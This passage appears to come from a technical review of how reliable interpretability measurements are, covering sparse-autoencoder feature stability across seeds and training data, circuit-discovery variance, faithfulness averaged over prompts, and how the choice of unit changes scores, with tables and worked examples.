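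A change of corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on different text. The explainer described one Pythia feature as bacteria and infections when given text from the Pile, and as computer viruses when given code. Both descriptions scored well on simulation (0.87 and 0.79), and both may be right if the feature represents infection in a broad sense. Differences in score between web pages and code can therefore reflect how the feature behaves rather than measurement error.

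Van der Ben and colleagues answer that specialisation cannot explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is unclear. They report a top-ten overlap of 0.68 times chance for this pair on both models, the same as their average for all pairs of corpora on Pythia.

They also compared three types of SAE and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type and from each of the four choices in the procedure taken together. The type accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of model and measure, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. The exact shares are uncertain, because some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table and the shifts between draws inflate the share attributed to draws. Even so, a developer who compares two types using scores from different papers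 could easily mistake a difference in procedure for a difference in quality.

### Training the SAE again

So far only the test has changed, but retraining an SAE can also change its features. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features.

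In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order but a different seed each time. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

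The 75% and the 30% come from different models and dictionary sizes and rest on different definitions of a match, so neither number describes SAEs in general. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder's directions, while Paulo and Belrose also take the encoder into account.

Choosing an SAE by its average reconstruction can make this problem worse. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features per token from 32 to 80, variance explained rose from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of features that almost never reappeared also rose, from 5% to 12%. ReLU SAEs had almost no such features but explained less variance, between 0.833 and 0.856. A JumpReLU SAE avoided this trade-off, reaching 0.902 with a share of only 4%. More training helped up to a point, but about 8% of features in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

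The lost features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words than ideas. Removing them did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable features. This is reassuring for a developer who needs good average performance, but an auditor should be more careful, because both measures of damage are averages over tokens and would barely change if a feature for a rare danger were lost.

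Checking consistency can also expose features that would pass on explanation scores alone. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The SAEs could still get high detection scores, but few of their features reappeared with a new seed.

A feature found by one SAE may seem to be missing from another because the two SAEs divide the same small subspace of activation space into different features. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles, and another has a feature pointing midway between them. That feature has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of the three, so it matches none of them, even though it lies entirely in the space they span.

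Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the ordinary features almost perfectly every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described the other SAEs' unstable features well. Some overlap would occur by chance, because the shared region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable features. It is plausible that many unstable features are different ways of dividing the same region, but the result does not establish this for any particular feature. If "harmful requests" were such a feature, its information might survive retraining even if the feature an auditor had chosen did not.

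Training on less data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million, and the mean explanation scores were 0.703 and 0.712. The individual features were much less alike. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference SAE, each with a similarity above 0.7.

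| Tokens used in training | ReLU features recovered | BatchTopK features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Much of the gap comes from the strict threshold. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK features. But a counterpart can still have a different meaning. In one pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. The 29% means that good average scores are no reason to expect a particular feature to reappear after retraining. It does not prove that 50 million tokens are too few, since two full-length runs may themselves share only a minority of their features.

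### Finding a circuit again

The same thing happens to circuits. A typical automatic search estimates how much replacing the signal along one connection (ablating it) changes the model's output, averages this effect over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate with a margin of error. In GPT-2 small, they found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. It often exceeded the mean when they used the fast approximation that researchers usually use instead of exact ablations.

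To see what this does to the circuit, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran the search on each one. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Overlap is the average Jaccard index between the connections of two circuits.

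| Task | Model | Circuit error (mean ± standard deviation) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Verbs | GPT-2 small | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.66 |
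| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.69 |

The second row is the clearest case of a stable score with unstable parts. The error hardly changed from one dataset to the next, but the circuits' overlap was only 0.33, which means that two circuits of equal size share half their connections. Méloux and colleagues summarise the table with an average overlap of 0.56, but the individual values range from 0.33 to 1.00. Four of the circuits also give a different output from the model on most prompts. Their instability matters less, because nobody should rely on them anyway. The only circuit that never changed is one of the two most faithful, both of which are in GPT-2.

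Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the prompts did. Across the five combinations of task and model with figures for both, the average overlap was 0.80 after rephrasing and 0.43 after resampling. Some of the instability may therefore come from having too few distinct prompts, which researchers could fix. Overlap does not measure whether a circuit works equally well on every prompt template.

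The search settings also affected which circuit was found. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and six gave a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20. One of these six circuits had 28 connections. Another had 10, only three of which were also in the larger circuit. A researcher who looked only at the error would have no reason to prefer either circuit.

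### Thousands of defensible analyses

An analyst has to choose many such settings at once. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how often two competent analysts would reach different conclusions about the same model. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a provider files an account based on a circuit, a second analyst should be able to reach a compatible account.

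Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. The study combined different search methods, ablations, ways of corrupting prompts, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and random samples of prompts, all taken from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Mahale published the thresholds and analysis plan before the main run, so they could not have been chosen to get a striking result.

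Two randomly chosen combinations of choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which applied to 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour was in many components in early layers. The next most common, which applied to 28%, was that it was in a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered the rate only to 59.4%.

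Circuit size explains much more of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and circuits that different would be expected to lead to different statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%. This is the better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour occurs. It is still high for evidence in an audit, although random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, 38% of the time.

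An obvious objection is that a model may contain several circuits that do the same job, in which case two analysts could describe different circuits and both be right. Mahale tested this by checking which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

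$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is right for the whole collection but answers only part of the objection. Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, and a third of the circuits had just 10 connections. A circuit that gets half the answers right has not captured the behaviour, so its disagreement with another such circuit is weak evidence about whether good circuits are interchangeable. Among the largest circuits, agreement reached 92%, but kappa stayed low because it depends on whether two circuits share their few remaining mistakes. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections also led to the same statement. A stronger test would compare only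 circuits that perform the task well and are small enough for an analyst to learn something specific from them.

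## Circuit faithfulness averaged over prompts

Researchers usually average a circuit's faithfulness over many prompts, but a circuit with a good average can still behave differently from the full model on many of those prompts.

### The name-completion circuit

Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". One way to solve it is to list the names, remove the one that appears twice and give the remaining name.

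In 2023 Kevin Wang's team published a circuit that does roughly this in GPT-2 small. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, describe the main groups of heads in the circuit. Name mover heads copy an earlier name and make it more likely to come next. S-inhibition heads use the repetition of "John" to steer the name movers away from that name. Negative name movers make the names they attend to less likely, and backup name movers take over when a researcher ablates the main name movers.

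Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The logit difference on this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 4 makes "Mary" about 55 times as likely as "John", and a negative difference makes "John" more likely.

Let $m(x)$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the difference after a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness on that prompt is

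$$f(x) = \frac{c(x)}{m(x)} \times 100\%.$$

At 100%, the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. Above 100%, it separates the two names more strongly than the model does. If the model is right and the score is below zero, the circuit gives the wrong name. Many later papers subtract a baseline from both logit differences, usually the logit difference after ablating everything, so that a score of zero means the circuit does no better than that baseline.

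Kevin Wang's team replaced the activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences that contain three different names. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's average logit difference.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 6 on the first and 2 on the second. The circuit's faithfulness scores are 150% and 50%, which average 100%, the same as for a circuit that matches the model exactly. This circuit still gives the right name on both prompts. But a circuit that scores 250% and −50% also averages 100%, and it gives the wrong name on the second prompt.

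A circuit can score above 100% on faithfulness if it leaves out components that suppress the correct answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two automatically discovered circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) had average scores of 117% and 149%.

Miller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the 26-head circuit one prompt at a time. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they encouraged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

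The circuit also scored consistently higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary… John", known as BABA) than on prompts where it comes second ("Mary and John… John", known as ABBA).

### Two ways to average a ratio

Researchers can average the logit differences over all prompts and then divide the circuit's average by the full model's, as Kevin Wang's team did, or they can calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. The two methods can give very different results, as three invented prompts show.

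| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Second | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |

The ratio of the means is $8.3/8.1$, or 102%. The mean of the ratios is $(90 + 90 + 1{,}100)/3$, or 427%. Neither figure is close to any prompt's score. When Miller and colleagues tried both methods on the IOI circuit, the mean of the ratios was much higher.

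The gap arises because the ratio of means is a weighted average of the same percentages:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{m_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

The third prompt has a weight of $0.1/8.1$, about 1%, in the ratio of means and a weight of one third in the mean of ratios.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, recommend the ratio of means for two reasons. Search methods add up each connection's effect over all prompts, so they look for a circuit that reproduces the summed behaviour, which is what the ratio of means measures. The ratio of means also keeps a few prompts with tiny effects from dominating the result.

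These are good reasons to avoid the mean of ratios, but the ratio of means allows errors to cancel. In the table, the circuit is 0.4 too low on each of two prompts and 1.0 too high on the third, so the total is off by only 0.2. Summing the absolute errors before dividing prevents this. The total error is then $1.8/8.1$, or 22% of the model's effect. For the two prompts that scored 150% and 50%, the same calculation gives an error of 50%, while the ratio of means shows none.

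### Dividing by a near-zero effect

Wu and colleagues also give the best reply to the concern about single prompts. They argue that most variation between prompts is harmless, and that the extreme scores come from the formula rather than bad circuits.

A circuit chosen for its average score over many prompts may fit some prompts better than others, but this does not fully explain why scores vary. Scores still varied greatly when a separate circuit, with a fixed number of connections, was found for each prompt. On one set of prompts about subject–verb agreement, most of these circuits were close to the model, but one had an error 20 times the size of the model's effect, even though the search had used only that prompt.

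The error for that prompt also rose unexpectedly as the circuit grew, from 0.27 times the model's effect with 31 connections to about 80 times at a larger size. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by chance, so a single score doesn't reliably show whether the circuit works as the model does. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size.

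They then compared these scores with the size of the model's effect on each prompt. The relative error was largest where the effect was close to zero, partly because it is calculated by dividing by the effect. However, the absolute error tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits with the most extreme scores were not the ones whose outputs differed most from the model's.

The relative error grows as the effect shrinks because a circuit with a fixed number of connections leaves out a larger share of what produces the output. A few connections account for most of the total on prompts with a large effect. Those connections contribute much less when the effect is small, while the many minor ones contribute about as much as they do on large-effect prompts.

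Wu and colleagues found these trends in two small models on three tasks, including IOI, though the detailed examples come from subject–verb agreement. There were exceptions, such as the task of predicting a later year, where the absolute error first rose with the size of the effect and then fell. They therefore left out the prompts with the largest effects when measuring that trend.

Scores in the tens of thousands of percent arise largely because the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the score is 10,100%, although the circuit is off by only 1. Such a score therefore doesn't measure how badly a circuit fails.

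The reply is less convincing as an explanation of the 50-point spread in the middle half of the prompts. GPT-2 small gives the right name on about 99% of ordinary IOI prompts, so its logit difference is probably close to zero on only a small minority, too few to produce that spread. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits from their own search method, not the published 26-head circuit. The difference between ABBA and BABA prompts appears even in the ratio of means, which gives little weight to prompts with tiny effects.

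A prompt with a small effect can also matter because the model is almost undecided on it. On the third invented prompt, counting only the two names, the full model gives the right name a 52% chance and the circuit gives it 75%. The score of 1,100% exaggerates this gap, but if the full model's logit difference had been slightly lower, it would have favored the wrong name while the circuit still favored the right one.

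### Prompts the model gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They split the IOI prompts into those GPT-2 small gets right and those it gets wrong, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. Faithfulness in the table is a ratio of means, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
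|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The last three circuits come from automatic search methods. The published circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956, but it gives the right answer on 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Someone using it to study why the model makes mistakes would find that it usually doesn't reproduce them.

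The model's errors may be close calls, where a small difference in the circuit could change the answer. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers on which the model was about equally undecided. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap disappeared. For one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for errors. On IOI, however, a gap remained for every circuit and ablation type they tested, so close calls explain only part of the gap.

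They also looked for parts of the model that would make the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, GPT-2 small made 225 errors, and the published circuit reproduced 14% of them. Adding 63 more combinations of an attention head and a token position raised this to 75%, more than random additions of the same kind did. The extended circuit also did better than a control that only shifted the logits towards the repeated name. This suggests that the published circuit leaves out identifiable parts of the model that produce these errors.

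The extended circuit reproduces about 137 more of the model's errors, but it also disagrees with the model on about 106 more of the prompts the model gets right. Average agreement over all prompts therefore rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Not every circuit has this weakness. One circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function gave the model's answer on 69.4% of the prompts the model got wrong and 65.6% of those it got right. The IOI errors are easy to miss partly because they make up less than 1% of the prompts.

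### Different templates, different circuits

An average can also combine prompts that the model handles in different ways. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written from many sentence templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none.

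The high overlap within each group suggests that the differences between groups don't come only from sampling. Circuits also change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts, but sampling alone would make circuits within a group differ about as much as circuits from different groups. Wu and colleagues found that the template also affected circuits on IOI and on predicting a later year, and in a second model, Pythia-160M. The groups were less distinct for predicting a later year, where most of the templates formed a continuum.

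A circuit from one template can even have the opposite effect on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", where the next word should be a verb that agrees with "parent". The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones. It was 0.12 for the full model and 0.07 for the prompt's own circuit, but −0.22 for the first prompt's circuit. This single pair was chosen to show that a reversal is possible, so it doesn't indicate how common reversals are.

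Wu and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in an unlimited number of ways. The many templates for subject–verb agreement produced only two groups of circuits. If new templates usually fall into existing groups, a researcher could describe a task with a short list of circuits. But nobody can tell in advance which group a new template belongs to, so a circuit's score on familiar templates is weak evidence of how it will score on a new one.

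*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a method that traces a circuit from one ordinary run of the model. The circuits for single IOI prompts again formed clear clusters, which are unlikely to be a side effect of ablation because the method doesn't use it. The same heads received different signals in different clusters. When the task was translated into other languages, the model reused many components but often passed language-specific signals between them. The model can therefore use the same heads differently on two prompts, which a list of the circuit's heads would not show.

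### How often circuits transfer

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name. One version of IOI, for example, replaces "John" and "Mary" with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections and another 200 to test it.

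A circuit found for one version usually scores slightly lower on another version than that version's own circuit does, so they estimated how large a drop chance alone could produce. For each version, they drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. After they excluded one version with a noise floor of about 122 percentage points, the noise floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 points, with a median of 5.6. They counted a transfer as a failure if the drop was larger than the noise floors of both versions.

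| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name (IOI) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, and some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The circuit found for the eighth box scored 0.93 on those prompts.

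The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for ordinary names scored 27 points lower on "Person X" prompts than those prompts' own circuit. The "Person X" circuit scored 13 points lower on ordinary-name prompts than the ordinary-name circuit. Both drops exceeded the noise floor of 4 points. Pairs that replaced names with letters also failed in both directions in the other two models.

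The 86 one-way failures are harder to interpret because one circuit may be worse than the other overall. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ABBA prompts scored 0.59 on ABBA and 0.52 on BABA, while the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85 on BABA. That gap on BABA counts as a failure, but the ABBA circuit was mediocre on both prompt types, and the BABA circuit scored almost as well on ABBA, at 0.55.

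The noise floor also doesn't account for chance in the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, only in the choice of test prompts. Circuits found from two halves of the same version had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58, compared with a median of 0.45 for the pairs that failed both ways. A drop of 54 points is far too large for this to matter, but it could matter for one of the seven pairs, which qualified with a drop of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

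Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts automatically by the connections that mattered most for each prompt. Their method separated the two versions in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, the circuits found from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. This is another reason not to count all 86 one-way failures as evidence of separate mechanisms.

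### A pooled circuit that fails a minority

Suppose 80% of the prompts in a dataset use template A and 20% use template B, and a search averages each connection's effect over all of them. A connection with an effect of 1.0 on B and none on A averages 0.20. A connection with an effect of 0.3 on A and none on B averages 0.24, so it ranks higher. A search for a small circuit could therefore keep minor connections for A and leave out major ones for B. A researcher might then find results like the following invented ones.

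| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A (80%) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 98% |
| Template B (20%) | 4.0 | 1.2 | 30% |
| All | 4.0 | 3.36 | 84% |

According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80%, and this one would qualify.

The ratio of means can hide an even worse failure if the model's effect on template B is smaller. Suppose the full model's logit difference on B is 1.0 and the circuit's is −0.5, so the circuit typically gives the wrong name. Overall faithfulness is then $3.02/3.40$, or 89%, higher than before. If two papers use different mixes of templates, a circuit that does better on every template can still have the lower overall score, as in Simpson's paradox.

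Rai and colleagues found a circuit that comes close to this example. They searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using ABBA and BABA prompts together, and measured each connection's effect by direct ablation. The circuit scored 0.94 on the pooled prompts and 0.95 on BABA prompts, but only 0.57 on ABBA prompts. A circuit found on ABBA prompts alone scored 0.87 on them, so the low score was avoidable.

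If the pooled test contained the same kinds of prompt as the separate tests, these figures imply that ABBA prompts had at most about 5% of the weight in the pooled score, either because there were few of them or because the model's effect on them was small. A reader who saw only the 0.94 could not tell how little the ABBA prompts counted.

A circuit found on pooled prompts can still work well on the minority task. Rai and colleagues also mixed pairs of different tasks and found that one circuit could often serve both. In GPT-2 small, they mixed IOI with a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence. When IOI made up 30% of the data, the pooled circuit scored 88% as high on IOI as a circuit found for IOI alone, and at 40% it did equally well. These circuits contained 5% of the model's connections, which left room for parts of both mechanisms, but a smaller circuit would have less room.

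A circuit that serves both groups can be misleading in another way. In Llama-3.1-8B, a pooled circuit, found on an equal mix of addition and the box task, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the pooled circuit, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A researcher who assumed all the prompts belonged to one task would see good scores and might describe two mechanisms as one. This does not always happen. With a cruder search method, the pooled circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

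### When the worse circuit scores higher

A developer who only wants to choose between two circuits might still trust the average, since both are tested on the same prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing circuits of equal size. They ran four automatic search methods up to 30 times on each of four tasks with published circuits, including IOI.

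Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, measured on 100 prompts, was how closely the circuit's next-token probabilities matched the full model's. Agreement, measured on 100 other prompts, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, on the later-year task, a correct answer. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with lower agreement had better faithfulness. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, how many percentage points of agreement a developer would lose on average by choosing the more faithful circuit from such a pair.

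| Search method | Activations from another prompt | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The column headings show what replaced the activations outside the circuit when the researchers measured faithfulness. For agreement, they always used activations from another prompt. The first column is the fairer test because both scores use the same kind of ablation. Its misranking rates run from 13.2% to 24.4%. Choosing at random would misrank about half of the untied pairs, so faithfulness is still a useful guide, but far from reliable.

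Most of the losses in that column are small. A loss of 1 percentage point is about one test prompt in 100, so in many of the misranked pairs a different set of test prompts might have changed which circuit counted as worse. Geng and colleagues also made thousands of pairs by swapping connections or heads in and out of the published circuits, and some of these had larger losses. Of the 2,879 pairs that faithfulness misranked when measured with activations from another prompt, 333 had a loss of at least 5 points.

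They think this happens because ablation changes the circuit's inputs. The circuit's heads normally receive signals from the rest of the model, but during the test they receive substitutes. A circuit can score well because the substitutes don't disrupt it much, even if it reproduces the model's answers less often.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs, half of them from small models built with known circuits, and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then had the better faithfulness score, both on the prompts used to choose which signals to restore and on new ones. The search made up to 50 attempts per pair, so this result would be stronger evidence if we also knew how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. The smallest changes are more persuasive. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of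 signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

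## How the choice of unit changes the score

Researchers have to decide what to count before they can calculate an average. The same activations can give different averages for neurons, the features of a small SAE and the features of a large one. Geographers face the same problem, which they call the modifiable areal unit problem, when they choose the areas for a map.

### Redrawing the boundaries

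Suppose a town has eight blocks in two rows of four, with 100 workers in each block. In both rows, the blocks have 24, 0, 4 and 4 unemployed workers, so the town's unemployment rate is 8%. The council gives aid to every district with unemployment above 10%, and it can draw the districts in several ways.

| Districts | Rates | Districts that get aid |
|---|---|---|
| Eight single blocks | 24%, 24%, 0%, 0%, 4%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
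| Four pairs of neighbours in the same row | 12%, 12%, 4%, 4% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Four pairs of neighbours in the same column | 24%, 0%, 4%, 4% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Left and right halves | 12%, 4% | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Whole town | 8% | 0 of 1 |

The same people are unemployed in every row of the table. Geographers call a change caused by using larger areas the scale effect, and a change caused by redrawing boundaries while keeping areas the same size the zoning effect. Gehlke and Biehl noticed in 1934 that correlations between census figures depend on how the areas are grouped. Robinson's figures for states and divisions are another example.

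The choice of unit can also change the average. If the council merged only the two blocks with 24% unemployment, the mean rate over the seven remaining districts would be 5.7%, because those blocks would count once instead of twice. Weighting each district by its number of workers would bring the mean back to 8%. This works because everyone agrees that the council should count workers, but interpretability researchers have no such agreement about what a feature's "population" is.

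### Neurons and their signs

In many current models, a neuron computes two numbers from its input, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that stays close to zero unless $g$ is positive. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the activations that later layers read, where $w$ is a fixed direction. A negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. It also has different causes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a strongly active neuron responds to one input pattern when its activation is positive and to a nearly unrelated pattern when it is negative. They therefore count every neuron as two features.

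The choice of unit alone can change a percentage. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment on all 442,368 MLP neurons of the model Qwen3-8B. The model was pushed along each neuron's direction $w$, then in the opposite direction, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, it said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. That is 3.9% of replies, but the share of neurons that produced at least one such reply could be anywhere from 3.9% to 7.7%, depending on how many did so in both directions.

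### Feature splitting

Researchers also choose the size of an SAE's dictionary. A larger dictionary often splits one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE might have one "harmful requests" feature, while a larger one has separate features for phishing, weapons and poisons.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains splitting as a result of the training objective. It proves that no optimal feature is active only when a particular other feature is active. A "phishing" feature nested inside "harmful requests" would break this rule. Training can fix this through absorption, where the general feature stays inactive on phishing emails. An SAE can therefore divide harmful requests into five kinds even if the model does not.

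Splitting can raise the mean score without improving most of the descriptions. Take an invented SAE with nine features that score 0.80 and a broad "harmful requests" feature that scores 0.60. The mean is 0.78. A larger SAE keeps the nine features and splits the tenth into five narrow ones that score 0.95 each:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.80 + 5 \times 0.95}{14} \approx 0.854.$$

If harmful requests still counted for a tenth of the total, the mean would be only 0.815. About half of the increase therefore comes from better descriptions and the rest from counting one concept five times. Repeated counting could also explain some of the rise in explanation scores that Karvonen and colleagues found in larger dictionaries.

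Splitting can also lower scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested features one at a time for specialised roles, and fewer passed in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama SAE had 32,768 features and the Gemma SAE had 16,384. If each had 500 specialised features, the pass rate would be 1.5% for Llama and 3.1% for Gemma. Also, when two features share what one could represent alone, each carries only part of the signal, so both may fall below the threshold for passing. The models differ in other ways, so dictionary size may explain only some of the gap.

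Shabalin and Piotrowski's results show how much the denominator matters. They trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, and counted how many features had a close match in a second transcoder trained with a different random seed.

| Dictionary size | Features that recur | Share of dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 29.6% |
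| 128,000 | 16,500 | about 13% | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% | 13.7% |

The largest transcoder has more than twice as many recurring features as the smallest, but a reader who saw only the share of the dictionary that recurs might conclude that large transcoders find almost nothing reliable.

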